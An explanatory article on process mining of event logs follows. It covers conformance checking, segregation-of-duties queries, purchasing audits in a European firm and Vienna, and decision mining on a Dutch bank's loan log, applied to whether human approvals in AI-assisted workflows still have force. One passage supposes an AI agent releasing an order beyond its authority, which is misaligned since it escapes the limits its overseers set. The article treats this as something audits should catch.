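# Process mining of event logs to reconstruct actual decision paths in AI-assisted workflows

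## How process mining works and three ways an approval can lose its force

Process mining is a family of techniques that use the time-stamped records kept by an organisation's software to reconstruct how work moved through the organisation. An insurer's claims system, for instance, stores a line whenever somebody registers a claim, asks for a document or releases a payment. Process mining tools put those lines in order, draw the routes the claims took and compare them with the written procedure. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and auditors use the method, mostly to find delays and breaches of rules.

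Process mining began in the late 1990s under the name "workflow mining". Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues recount in *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining* that organisations were then struggling to draw models of their processes that workflow software could run, and the first algorithms were meant to derive such models from data. Real processes varied too much for that plan to work, so researchers began to study the variation itself.

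In a common AI-assisted workflow, a model scores a claim or recommends a decision, and an employee has to approve it before any money is paid out. The approval exists so that a person can stop a bad recommendation. Process mining seems suited to checking, from an organisation's records, whether people still do that. Few published studies have tried, so much of the argument has to rely on older processes that don't involve AI.

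### Event logs

An event log is a table of recorded steps. Each row needs at least a case identifier, an activity name and a timestamp, and many logs add a performer and other data. Six rows of an invented claims log might look like this:

| Case | Activity | Timestamp | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Receive | 3 March, 09:02 | web-form |
| 101 | Score | 3 March, 09:03 | risk-model |
| 102 | Receive | 3 March, 09:10 | web-form |
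| 102 | Score | 3 March, 09:11 | risk-model |
| 101 | Pay | 3 March, 09:30 | payment-run |
| 102 | Review | 3 March, 10:15 | K. Lind |

A case is one item on its way through the process, here a claim. Its trace is the ordered list of its recorded steps. Claim 101 has the trace Receive, Score, Pay. Claim 102 has the trace Receive, Score, Review, and is still open. (Events in real systems often belong to several things at once, such as an order and two invoices, and a newer format, the object-centric event log, allows for that.)

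Most tools share a vocabulary for such tables, the XES (eXtensible Event Stream) standard. A task force of the engineers' association IEEE released the first version in 2010, IEEE adopted it as an official standard in 2016, and a revision followed in September 2023. XES defines how to store an event and what its fields mean, but it doesn't require a log to record who or what performed each event. The performer field holds plain text, so it can contain a person's name, a staff number or the name of a program.

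XES also has a field for the stage a step has reached, with values such as "start" and "complete". Systems often record only the completion, so an analyst can see when an approval ended but not how much of the time before it was work and how much was waiting.

### From rows to a process map

The simplest picture of a log is a directly-follows graph. Each activity is a node, and the number on the arrow from one activity to another is how often the second came immediately after the first within the same case. In the six rows, Score comes immediately after Receive twice, once per claim, and Pay and Review each come immediately after Score once. No arrow runs from Score to Receive, because the second and third rows belong to different claims. The usual method also adds an artificial start and end to every trace, which here produces an arrow from Review to the end. That arrow is misleading because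 claim 102 has not ended, so it is better to set open cases aside first.

Suppose the insurer has 100 completed claims. Ninety went through Receive, Score, Review, Approve and Pay, and ten went straight from Score to Pay. In the graph, the arrow from Score to Review is labeled 90 and the arrow from Score to Pay is labeled 10. The whole graph shows ten payments without an approval.

Directly-follows graphs do worse when two steps can happen in either order. The graph then has arrows in both directions between them, which looks like a loop. Van der Aalst and Carmona (2022), in *Process Mining Handbook*, illustrate this with a pizza that takes three toppings in any order. There are six possible sequences, but the directly-follows graph built from them permits infinitely many, including one that puts ten servings of each topping on the pizza.

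Better algorithms exist for process discovery, which means building a process model from the event log alone. One of the best known, the inductive miner, works from the top down. It searches the directly-follows graph for a way to split the activities into groups that stand in one of four relations:

- one group comes before the next;
- each case goes through only one of the groups;
- the groups run side by side, in any order;
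- one group repeats, with another group in between.

The algorithm then divides the log along the split and searches each part again, until every part holds a single activity. The 100 claims split into a sequence of five steps. In the part for Approve, 90 claims contain the step and 10 don't, so the inductive miner makes Approve optional. It makes Review optional for the same reason.

The basic inductive miner guarantees a model that can reproduce every trace in the log, so the ten payments without approval appear in the model as a permitted route. Comparing the log with that model therefore reveals no deviations. A discovered model describes what happened, so to detect a breach the analyst needs to get the rule from another source.

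### Why the tidy map is the wrong place to look

Graphs of real logs get crowded quickly, so most tools have sliders for simplifying them, but these can hide payments that skipped approval. In the example of the 100 claims, removing every arrow with a count below 11 deletes the arrow from Score to Pay, and the map then shows an approval before every payment. A reader can still notice that a route is missing, because Pay has a count of 100 while the only arrow into it has a count of 90. Removing the rare routes as whole cases hides this difference too, because all the counts drop to 90.

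Filtering by activity has the opposite effect. Review and Approve occur 90 times each, and the other three steps occur 100 times each. A cut-off of 95 removes both Review and Approve, so the map shows 100 claims going directly from Score to Pay without review or approval.

*Road Traffic Fine Management Process* (de Leoni and Mannhardt, 2015) is an event log from an information system that a local police force in Italy used for traffic fines. *Mining Bureaucracy Debt* (van der Aalst) counts 145,800 fines in the log and maps it three times. The first map uses only the three most common variants, or distinct sequences of steps, which cover 81% of the fines, and it can be understood at a glance. A map of the ten most common variants covers 97% of the fines and is still readable, but the map of all the fines is tangled.

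The simplest map leaves out 19% of the fines, or about 27,700, and van der Aalst places most of the compliance problems among them. The ten-variant map still leaves out about 4,400. A breach that affected one fine in 200 would occur in 729 cases and could still be missing from both maps.

Van der Aalst suggests using a simplified map as the draft of a desired process and then testing the full log against it. This is sensible when staff usually follow the rules. But if they skip a required approval most of the time, the draft will omit it too, so the written procedure is a safer starting point for checking approvals.

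### Checking a trace against the procedure

Conformance checking compares recorded traces with a model or rule for how the process should run. Its standard technique is alignment. The idea is to lay the recorded trace beside a path that the procedure allows, match as many steps as possible and charge for every step that has no partner. Suppose the insurer's documented path is Receive, Score, Review, Approve, Pay. Claim 101 aligns with it like this:

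| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trace | Receive | Score | (missing) | (missing) | Pay |
| Documented path | Receive | Score | Review | Approve | Pay |

Three columns match and add no penalty. The other two contain steps that the procedure requires but the log lacks, and each adds a penalty of 1. A recorded step with no place in the procedure would also add 1. Other pairings are possible, such as leaving the two Pay steps unmatched and treating the recorded one as superfluous and the required one as missing, which would bring the total to 4. The algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, which here is 2.

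To turn the cost into a score between 0 and 1, van der Aalst and Carmona divide it by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches at all. All three recorded steps would then be superfluous and all five required steps missing. The result is the fitness of the trace:

fitness = 1 − 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.75

A trace that follows the procedure exactly has a fitness of 1.

Fitness alone is not much use for judging approvals. Claim 102, which is still open and has nothing wrong with it, has three recorded steps and two missing ones (Approve and Pay), so its fitness is also 0.75. Averaging makes the measure even less useful. Over the 100 completed claims, the total cost is 20, and the worst case is 480 recorded steps plus 500 required ones. Fitness for the whole log is therefore 1 − 20/980, or about 0.98, even though one payment in ten went out without approval.

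Analysts can set a higher penalty for the gaps they care about. If a missing Approve has a penalty of 10 and every other deviation keeps a penalty of 1, the fitness of claim 101 falls to 1 − 11/17, about 0.35. The size of the penalty is a judgement, though, and a list of the cases in which Approve is missing is usually more informative than the score. An auditor concerned with a single approval may not need the alignment either, and can instead check each claim, yes or no, against the rule that every Pay must have an earlier Approve in the same case.

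### Bypassed, automated and hollowed-out approvals

An approval step can lose its force in three ways, and a missing approval is only one of them. Each shows up differently in the log.

| | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed approval | A required approval step did not take place | No approval event |
| Automated approval | The step took place, and software performed it | An approval event with a non-human performer |
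| Hollowed-out approval | The step stands under a human's name, and that human had no independent influence on the outcome | An approval event that looks normal |

Ordinary conformance checking finds bypassed approvals, as it did for claim 101, but it can miss them in systems that write a row for a skipped step. XES provides the values "manualskip" and "autoskip" for steps skipped by a user or a program. By default, tools identify an event by its activity name alone, so they count a row that reads "Approve, autoskip" as an approval. The bypass then doesn't appear in the results unless the analyst checks the extra field.

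Automated approvals pass the same check. Suppose claim 103 has all five steps in the right order, but the performer of Approve is a program called "auto-approve". The claim's fitness is still 1, because the alignment compares activities and ignores who performed them. Detecting the automation requires a second check, on performers. Van der Aalst and Carmona describe methods that first align the order of the steps and then test rules about data and staff. In one of their examples, only a manager at a bank may offer a customer a larger loan than the customer requested, and a different manager must give the final approval. The same methods can test a rule that the performer of Approve must be on a list of employees.

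A performer check works only if the log identifies performers well enough, and public logs vary a good deal in this. The documentation of *BPI Challenge 2019*, a log of purchase orders, states which users are human. The Italian fines log is less clear. In the extract that bupaverse's *The eventdataR* prints, the performer who created the first fine is "561", which could be an officer, a desk or a program. If a program runs under an employee's login, the check will pass it every time, because the log names the employee as the performer.

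Neither check detects hollowed-out approvals. Suppose two more claims go through all five steps, get the same score from the model and have K. Lind as the approver. Lind spends twenty minutes on one file and considers refusing before agreeing with the model, but approves the other with a click after seeing the score. If the system writes a single row when an approval is complete, the two claims can have the same entries in every column except the case number and the time. Both have a fitness of 1 and a human approver.

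More data can give grounds for suspicion. Start times would show which approvals took only four seconds, and recording the model's recommendation beside the final decision would show whether a reviewer has ever disagreed with it. Van der Aalst, writing about red tape, lists approvals that nearly always confirm an earlier recommendation among the candidates for removal or redesign, but he adds that a control which rarely changes a decision may still have a preventive effect. A diligent reviewer of an accurate model will also agree with it nearly every time. Decision mining, which learns from a log which recorded data predict the path a case takes, has the same limitation. It can establish that outcomes follow the model's score, but they would follow it whether the reviewer checked each case carefully or simply accepted every recommendation.

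The two kinds of reviewer act differently when the model is wrong. To tell them apart, an analyst needs cases where the recommendation is known to be bad, and a record of what the reviewer did with it. Ordinary event logs don't include labels showing which recommendations were bad.

The fines, loans and purchase orders come from ordinary administration, and the claims are invented examples, so none of them are findings about AI-assisted work. The logic of the checks still applies to such work because it depends on what a row contains, not on whether the score came from a neural network or a junior clerk.

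### Recorded actions and everything else

The problem with hollowed-out approvals comes from a general limit of process mining. An event log records actions, but not the attention or reasons behind them. A comment field may contain a stated reason, but entering it is just another recorded action, and the text may come from a template.

The log also lacks steps that nobody recorded, which weakens even the finding that looked safest. Claim 101 has no Approve event, which could mean that nobody approved it, or that a manager approved it by phone at 09:20 and a colleague released the payment. Van der Aalst points out that much administrative work happens outside the official systems, in emails, phone calls and private spreadsheets, and that employees sometimes seek informal approval before starting the formal procedure. The log can then show a correctly signed formal approval even though the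 real decision was made earlier and elsewhere.

Van der Aalst and Carmona treat both the log and the model as representations of a process, either of which may be faulty. A procedure may be out of date, or a system may leave out an activity for privacy reasons. A gap in an alignment therefore means only that the two representations disagree. Before concluding that an approval was bypassed, an analyst has to know the log coverage, meaning which steps, performers and data the available records include. In the insurer's case, the analyst would have to establish that the claims system writes a row for every approval and that staff have no other accepted way to give one.

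Adding a second source of records can help. The handbook gives the example of a bank manager who logs in and reads a neighbour's loan application. The event log has no row for this because reading is not a step in the process. The separate log of data access does have one, but it looks proper because managers are entitled to read applications. An analyst has to join the two logs to see that the manager had no task connected with that application. The same join could show whether a reviewer opened the claim file before approving the claim, but not whether the reviewer read it.

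## Purchasing audits at a European financial firm and the City of Vienna

Auditors can try these checks on real purchasing records. Most organisations want orders approved before they go to a supplier. *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, by Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, examines a multinational financial services firm in Europe, using records of orders invoiced in 2007. *Case Study*, by Handler and Preslmayr, describes an audit they carried out for the City of Vienna, using records of orders from 2019. Neither account mentions AI in the approvals, so the findings concern people and ordinary business software.

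### Building the log

The financial firm ran its purchasing on SAP, a business system that spreads the history of an order over many tables, so the researchers had to assemble the event log themselves. They interviewed people who knew the process and settled on seven activities: create the order, change a line, sign, release, record the goods receipt, record the invoice, and pay. Signing and releasing are both approvals. Every order must be released before it goes to the supplier, but some don't need to be signed.

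They also had to decide what counts as a case. An order can have several lines, such as one for ten laptops and another for forty chairs. Managers sign and release the order as a whole, but each payment refers to a single line. Jans and her co-authors chose the line, which lets an analyst follow a purchase through to its payment. The drawback is that every line inherits all the approvals of its order. If someone changes the chair line and the managers approve the order again, the second approval also appears in the laptop line's trace.

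An invented invoice in the same paper illustrates what a log adds to the finished document. Mike enters an invoice for $100 at 8:23. At 8:43 John changes the amount to $120, and a minute later he signs it. The finished invoice has the higher amount and John's signature, and nothing on it looks wrong. Only the log contains the change, because the software recorded it automatically. (That independence from the employee is also what makes event logs a form of surveillance.)

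### What 10,000 order lines contained

Jans, Lybaert and colleagues, in *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, appear to use the same log, since the most common sequence occurs 3,066 times in both papers. They drew 10,000 order lines at random from 402,108 to keep the computation manageable. The sample contained 161 different sequences of steps, but eight of them covered 91% of the lines. These are the seven most common:

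| Sequence | Order lines |
|---|---|
| Create, Sign, Release, Invoice, Pay | 3,066 |
| Create, Sign, Release, Goods receipt, Invoice, Pay | 2,528 |
| Create, Change, Sign, Release, Goods receipt, Invoice, Pay | 1,393 |
| Create, Change, Sign, Release, Invoice, Pay | 633 |
| Create, Release, Change, Invoice, Pay | 599 |
| Create, Sign, Release, Change, Invoice, Pay | 546 |
| Create, Release, Invoice, Pay | 232 |

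The firm's own expert considered all seven consistent with its procedures, but an auditor would still have questions about these lines. Nobody signed 831 of them, somebody changed 1,145 after the last release, and the firm paid for 5,076 without recording that any goods had arrived.

A missing signature, a change after release and a missing goods receipt can each be legitimate. The firm waived the signature for one type of document and for one supplier, as long as the order stayed below a set value. A change after release might concern only the delivery address. An order line needs no goods receipt if an indicator on it is switched off, but the employee controls that indicator and could switch it off to avoid the check. The two papers propose tests for the signature waivers and for changes after approval, but they don't report the results.

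### Segregation of duties as a query

Segregation of duties is the rule that one person must not control two critical steps of the same transaction. Somebody who can both release an order and confirm that the goods arrived could make the firm pay for goods that never came. To look for this in a log, an analyst searches for cases in which both steps have the same performer. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the search could look like this:

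```
SELECT DISTINCT r.case_id
FROM log r
JOIN log g ON g.case_id = r.case_id
WHERE r.activity = 'Release'
  AND g.activity = 'Goods receipt'
  AND r.performer = g.performer
```

The query pairs every release with every goods receipt for the same order line, keeps the pairs with the same performer, and lists their order lines. Jans and Laghmouch (2023), in *Process Mining for Detailed Process Analysis*, write such controls as if-then rules. For instance, if a case contains both a first-level and a second-level approval, the two must have different performers.

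Checking who signed and who released an order requires a more careful query. Suppose Anna signs an order and Ben releases it. Someone then changes a line, so the order needs approval again, and this time Ben signs and Carla releases. A query like the one above would flag the order because Ben both signed and released it, but each round of approval involved two people, which satisfies the rule. The query therefore has to match each release with the most recent signature before it.

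Jans and colleagues ran their checks with a tool based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In every matched pair, the signature and the release came from two different people. In 21 cases, however, the person who released the order also recorded the goods receipt. The firm had not configured SAP to prevent this. Jans and colleagues report the gap in the control but not whether anyone exploited it.

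Because the sample was random, it also allows a rough estimate for the whole log. At a rate of 21 in 10,000, the same person would have released the order and recorded the receipt on about 840 of the 402,108 lines. The 10,000 sampled lines contained no signature violations, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the full log could still contain up to about 120.

A query that checks whether the same person performed two activities also passes any case in which one of the activities is missing. The 831 lines without a signature can't fail the test for signing and releasing, because they have no signer to compare with the releaser. Rows with an empty performer field drop out too, because SQL doesn't treat two empty values as equal. An analyst should count both groups before reporting that a control worked.

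### Why a deviation is not yet a violation

One employee in the sample had made 1,733 releases and 1,512 signatures. Employees may do both, as long as they don't sign and release the same purchase, so these totals don't prove a breach, even though they look like a serious one. A check of each case found none in which the same person had both signed and released.

Treating each order line as a case also produced false alarms. In three lines, a goods receipt came directly after a signature, which suggested that the goods had arrived before anyone released the order. The first of these that Jans and colleagues examined for their fraud study had the trace Create, Sign, Release, Sign, Goods receipt, Release. Someone had released the order before the goods arrived, and the second signature and release probably resulted from a change to another line of the same order. The other two cases had the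 same explanation.

Another 55 lines had a payment directly after a release, with no invoice in between. Either the invoice had arrived before that release, or the firm had paid without one. In the audit paper's later check, every payment had an earlier invoice with the same reference number, which supports the first, harmless explanation.

Badly chosen rules can do more damage than a badly chosen case. *Process Mining*, a project outline from Rutgers AICPA Data Analytics Research on testing controls automatically, gives an order released without a signature as an example of an unacceptable sequence. At the financial firm, that rule would flag at least 831 lines in the sample, all of which followed sequences that the firm's expert had accepted. Auditors would need to write the firm's exceptions into the rule, and they would need the document type, supplier and order value in the log to test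 those exceptions.

### The Vienna audit

The Viennese auditors examined all 2,550 purchasing cases from 2019. Their main findings on approvals were these:

| Rule | What the records contained | The auditors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases an order | 17% of invoiced orders had no release | Acceptable, because all were office supplies, which need none |
| Two authorised people release any order above €20,000 | One order had two releases, but one of the two people lacked the authority | A possible weakness in the controls |
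| The order comes before the invoice | About 7% of cases began with an invoice | Some employees bought without prior authorisation |
| Someone checks every invoice before payment | Staff recorded the checks inconsistently | Unclear whether the checks took place |
| Two people release an invoice that differs from the order by more than 10% or €1,000 | Individual invoices lacked the second person | More controls needed |

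The largest number in the table turned out to be harmless, but a single order above €20,000 exposed a weakness. It would have passed most of the checks described so far, because it had every required step in the right sequence and two different people released it. The auditors needed information from outside the trace about who was allowed to release orders of that value to find the problem.

The 7% that began with an invoice failed differently. Staff entered the order only after the supplier had billed for it, so any release came too late to prevent the purchase, though the record can still contain a complete set of approvals. This is the closest either audit comes to a hollowed-out approval, and it is visible here from the sequence of events.

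The log didn't fully cover the invoice checks, so the gaps aren't evidence that anyone bypassed them. The finding is still useful because an organisation can't rely on a control it can't demonstrate. Another 1.4% of cases contained only an order, and these looked like cancellations that nobody had entered.

Handler and Preslmayr also had to build more than one data set, because an order can lead to several invoices and an invoice can cover several orders. They analysed some questions by order and others by invoice. They had no direct access to the live system and relied on the audited organisation to supply data for cross-checking. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, auditors should consider whether such information is accurate and complete. For a log, that includes asking who extracted it and which cases they left out.

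The two auditors could not say what percentage of cases followed the prescribed process, because the process was too complex and they had to simplify the data to analyse it at all. They could still answer narrower questions about individual rules, and those answers were enough to support their recommendations on approvals.

### Testing every case and sorting the results

Auditors have traditionally examined a sample of transactions, which works poorly for rare failures. If 21 order lines in 10,000 break a rule, an auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 12% chance of seeing any of them. A query over the whole log finds all 21, provided the log is complete and the rule is right.

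Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014), in *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, compared process mining with conventional auditing on procurement data that a leading global bank's internal auditors had already examined. Process mining revealed payments made without approval, breaches of segregation of duties and violations of the bank's own procedures, none of which the auditors had detected. The study is the most direct evidence here that event logs can reveal bypassed approvals that a competent audit misses.

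Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, likewise used every case in a log from a large European bank. They separated acceptable sequences from notable ones and looked for breaches of segregation of duties. They then searched for employees involved in several possible violations, work done at weekends, and cases that took unusually long. Searching by employee can connect breaches that look minor individually.

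When auditors test every purchase, someone has to deal with all the results. Jans and Laghmouch describe how an auditor can work through them in groups. If many purchases lack a goods receipt, for example, the auditor proposes an explanation, such as that they were services, and tests it against the data. The auditor clears the cases that fit and tries another explanation for the rest, perhaps that certain suppliers deliver to a site that doesn't record receipts. Any cases that remain unexplained go on a list of potential anomalies.

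The Vienna audit cleared its unreleased orders in much the same way, since all of them were recorded as office supplies. This method is efficient, but it relies on the tested field being correct. If an employee had entered a different purchase as office supplies, the test would have cleared that too.

Even after such sorting, there may be too many cases to investigate. The Viennese auditors sampled only the irregular cases, where they had reason to suspect a problem. Jans and Hosseinpour (2018), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, object that sampling the exceptions undermines the strength of testing the full population. They have a point, since a serious violation can again be missed if its case isn't sampled. But sampling from a few hundred suspicious cases is still much more likely to find a violation than sampling from all cases.

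Their alternative is to train a classifier on the auditor's judgements. The auditor labels some deviations as acceptable or not, and the classifier labels the rest or marks them as uncertain. Uncertain cases go back to the auditor, whose answers become new training data. The paper sets out a framework and doesn't measure how many violations such a classifier would wrongly clear. Using the classifier would also make the audit an AI-assisted workflow, so the organisation should keep a record of which deviations a person examined and which the classifier dismissed.

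In *Validating Process Mining*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues propose taking into account the value of each transaction and the auditor's assessment of risk. This makes sense for financial audits, where a missing approval on a €50,000 order matters more than one on a box of pens. Transaction value would be a poor guide for approvals that protect people, because a wrongly refused benefit payment may be a small sum and still leave someone unable to pay the rent.

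### What carries over to AI-assisted approvals

None of these studies tested the queries on a log in which a model recommends or makes decisions. The queries should still run on such a log, but some of their assumptions would need to change.

Segregation of duties assumes that two names belong to two people who can disagree. If one service account (a login used by software) signs an order and another releases it, the query finds two different performers and reports no violation, even when the same model made both decisions. An organisation could fix this by keeping a register of the person or system behind each account and having the query compare register entries instead of account names.

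If an AI agent released an order beyond its authority, the trace could look as complete as the one for the Vienna order above €20,000. Auditors would need a list of the accounts allowed to approve each kind of decision, with the limits that applied on the day of the approval. Permissions change, so auditors who check last year's approvals against today's list can wrongly reject or accept them.

Some of the warning signs that Chiu and Jans looked for would be of little use for software accounts. Programs normally run on weekends, and a software account that handles thousands of cases will probably appear in more violations than any employee's account. Analysts would do better to examine human and software accounts separately.

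The purchasing logs are much less useful for detecting approvals that have become a formality. The sample rows that Jans and her co-authors print from the financial firm's log give dates but no clock times, so an approval given within seconds would not stand out.

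## A Dutch bank's loan log and what approvals depended on

The purchasing audits could establish who approved an order, but not what the decision depended on. Decision mining tries to find this out by looking for recorded data that predict which way a case went. Several teams have tried it on a log of loan applications that a Dutch lender supplied for the 2017 BPI Challenge, an annual process mining competition. Researchers still use the log, for example as test data in *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025).

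### The log and its automated account

The log, which van Dongen (2017) published as *BPI Challenge 2017*, covers the applications filed through the lender's online system in 2016, with events up to the start of February 2017. The competition page, *Seventh International Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC’17)* (BPI Challenge, 2017), lists 31,509 applications, 42,995 offers and 1,202,267 events. Each offer has a field for the customer's credit score. The page doesn't explain how the lender calculated the score or whether employees relied on it, so the log can illustrate the method but isn't known to record AI-assisted approvals.

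A customer applies online, or an employee enters the application. Software first assesses the online applications. An employee then contacts the customer, completes the application and sends one or more offers. If the customer returns a signed offer, the bank checks the documents and grants or refuses the loan. *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute* (Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht, 2017) reports that 55% of applications ended in a loan, 12% in a refusal and 33% in a cancellation.

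The log contains 149 performers, described only as employees or systems. *Analysis of Loan Process Using Various Process Mining Techniques* (Ryu, Lim and colleagues, 2017) plots each account's events over time to find the automated ones. User_1 worked without interruption, while the others rested on Sundays and worked about nine hours a day. The paper concludes that User_1 was software, which is convincing but remains an inference.

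Ryu and colleagues also treated steps that took no time as automated, which is much less reliable. The log records only one timestamp for each status change, so every status change has a duration of zero, whether a person or the system made it.

Wangikar, Chandra and colleagues (2017), in *Driving Higher Operations Effectiveness in Banking*, used the account to separate automated from manual work. Of the 20,423 applications that customers created themselves, 16,802 passed the first assessment automatically and 3,621 needed an employee. The bank later refused 11.5% of the automatic group and 21.5% of the manual group. Blevi and colleagues understood that employees stepped in only after a technical error. If those errors were random, the two groups should have had similar refusal rates, so probably either the manual applications were weaker to begin with or employees handled them differently.

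### How decision mining works

Decision mining starts at a branch point, where a case can take one of several next steps. Suppose a lender has 1,000 completed applications, of which reviewers approved 600 and refused 400. The branch point comes after the review. The analyst builds a table with one row per application, showing the path it took and whatever the log had recorded about it before the decision, such as the score, the amount and the purpose of the loan.

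An algorithm then builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separate the approvals from the refusals. One common way to choose the questions uses Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. It is 0 when all cases in a group took the same path. For the whole table it is

1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48

Suppose reviewers approved 475 of the 500 applications with a score above 700, and 125 of the other 500. The impurity is 0.095 in the upper group and 0.375 in the lower one, which averages 0.235. The algorithm does this calculation for every field and every possible cut-off, chooses the split with the lowest average impurity, and then repeats the search inside each group.

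Each route through the finished tree is a rule. Here the tree might have only two rules: approve if the score is above 700, and refuse otherwise. They correctly predict 475 approvals and 375 refusals, which is 85% of the applications. A tree can also fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it, so the analyst sets some cases aside at the start and measures accuracy on those. The accuracy should be above 60%, because predicting approval every time would achieve that.

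### Rules that predict well and explain little

Ryu and colleagues identified three branch points in the loan log and found usable rules at only one. There, after the bank sent an offer, the application went either to a document check or to cancellation. Applications with a credit score above 270.5 tended to go to the document check.

The branch mostly depends on whether the customer replies, so the split at 270.5 is not good evidence that the score drives the bank's decisions. The cut-off is also strangely low. *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues, 2020) gives several rules derived from the same scores, all with cut-offs between 781 and 982. Blevi and colleagues noticed that many offers had no score. If the software treated a missing score as zero, the split may just separate offers with a score from offers without one.

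The other two branch points didn't separate approvals from refusals either. One led from the first assessment to either "accepted" or "complete application", although applications normally go through both. Such a branch can result from how events are recorded. Wangikar and colleagues found that the bank's system gives some events identical timestamps, so they can appear in any order. An analyst studying approvals has to choose a branch point by what it represents, because a process map also contains branches that don't reflect anyone's decision.

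Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, tested whether accurate rules make sense. They compared a basic decision tree, which checks one field at a time against a fixed number, with two methods that can also compare fields with each other. One was an existing tool called BranchMiner, and the other was an extended tree of their own. They used 90% of the cases for training and the rest for testing, with these accuracies:

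| Log | Basic tree | BranchMiner | Extended tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated factory checks | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| 2017 loan applications | 72% | 70% | 73% |
| 2020 travel expenses | 100% | 84.5% | 83% |

In the factory log, a part passed if three measurements each lay between a lower and an upper limit, which makes six conditions. The extended tree found all six, while the basic tree found none but still got every test case right because it used fixed numbers that happened to fit. It would start making mistakes if the factory changed the limits.

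For the loans, BranchMiner's only rule was that an offer is accepted if the credit score differs from the monthly cost. This must be true of nearly every offer, so the 70% is probably the share of offers that were accepted. If so, the two trees, with their long lists of conditions, did only two or three percentage points better than guessing "accepted" every time. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma had expected one sensible condition, that the bank offers at least as much as the customer requested. Only the extended tree included this condition, along with several that made no sense. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma suggest that the deciding factors may lie outside the log, such as an offer from another bank.

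On the travel log, the basic tree predicted perfectly which trips had gone over budget by using a field for the amount overspent. That field seems to restate the outcome, though Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma attribute the perfect result to overfitting. The extended tree compared the requested budget with the declared costs, which gave a less accurate but much more informative rule.

### Data from after the decision

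Blevi and colleagues predicted with 89.8% accuracy whether customers would sign an offer, using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its three most important inputs were the credit score, the total duration of the application and whether the customer's documents had been incomplete. Nobody knows the total duration until the application is over, and the bank checks documents only after the customer has returned a signed offer. The model's inputs therefore included consequences of the decision it was predicting.

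Timestamps don't always reveal this problem. The loan log stores the customer's choice on the event that created the offer, although the customer chose later. An analyst who removed all later events would still have that choice in the table. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma's basic tree used this field to predict acceptance.

Wangikar and colleagues handled this more safely by making a daily snapshot of each application and predicting its outcome only from events up to the end of that day. Even so, an analyst has to check for each field when its value became known.

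### Separating human from automated decisions

In a master's thesis, *Human decision point mining in semi-automated workflows*, Houwer (2020) tried to identify the human decisions in a log of IT support tickets. The idea came from online games, where researchers detect automated players by their behaviour. Houwer planned to build one model of all the decisions in the process and another of typically human behaviour, and compare the two.

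The attempt failed. After cleaning, the log had 11,746 complete tickets but very little information about each, and the decision mining tool couldn't build a tree from it. Houwer also found no established list of traits that mark a decision in a workflow as human and had to devise a model by hand, but the comparison produced no result. The extracted data had no column for the performer, so even the check on working hours that exposed User_1 was impossible. The thesis doesn't rule out the method, but it shows how much depends on which fields are extracted.

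Some decisions don't appear as branches. De Smedt, Hasić and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Holistic Discovery of Decisions in Process-Aware Information Systems*, point out that a decision can be a data value that matters only much later. In their insurance example, an early step retrieves a liability score, and a later one uses it to set the characteristics of the case. A model's output can work the same way. If a reviewer approves a loan and also accepts the amount that a model proposed, an analysis of the branch between approval and refusal will miss the decision about the amount.

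### Agreement and deference

Suppose a better log contained a model's recommendation and the reviewer's decision for 1,000 applications, and reviewers had confirmed 990 of the recommendations. Decision mining would find that decisions follow the recommendation, with an accuracy of 99%. The same figure could come from two very different offices:

| | Careful reviewers, accurate model | Deferential reviewers, weaker model |
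|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 10 | 1 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 9 |
| Recommendations confirmed | 990 | 990 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 108 |

The deferential reviewers don't assess the applications. They overturn one recommendation in a hundred because of slips or complaints, whether or not the recommendation was right.

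The ambiguity is easy to see in a formula. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers overturn, and *f* the share of correct ones that they overturn. Then

share overturned = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For the careful office this is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. For the deferential one it is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01, which is also 0.01. The log shows the total but none of the three unknowns, which can't be worked out from the acceptance rates known from Polish job centres, British immigration enforcement and a US health insurer either. The most important unknown is *c*, because if it is no higher than *f*, reviewers aren't detecting errors.

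A reviewer's decision can agree with a score the reviewer has never seen, because a low income may both lower the score and persuade the reviewer to refuse. Reviewers also have information that the log lacks. At the Dutch bank, employees phoned customers about missing documents, and the log records the work on those calls but not what anyone said. If a customer mentioned losing a job, a sensible refusal could look like random disagreement with the score.

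Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues tried to go beyond prediction by using the loan log to find changes to an offer that would cause more customers to accept it. They estimated the effect of each change by comparing similar customers with and without it. One of their rules is to extend repayment from at most 48 months to more than 120 for customers with scores from 899 to 943 and a first withdrawal below €8,304.

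Such a comparison works only if nothing outside the recorded data influences both who gets the change and how the case ends. The method can adjust for the fields in the log but not for what an employee heard on the phone. Some of the rules have another weakness, because they select customers by monthly cost, which falls when repayment takes longer. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues recommend a randomised trial before anyone acts on the rules.

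### Tests that separate the two

An analyst can use cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, or cases where the recommendation changes but the merits of the application don't. Four tests can supply cases of one kind or the other. The figures below are invented.

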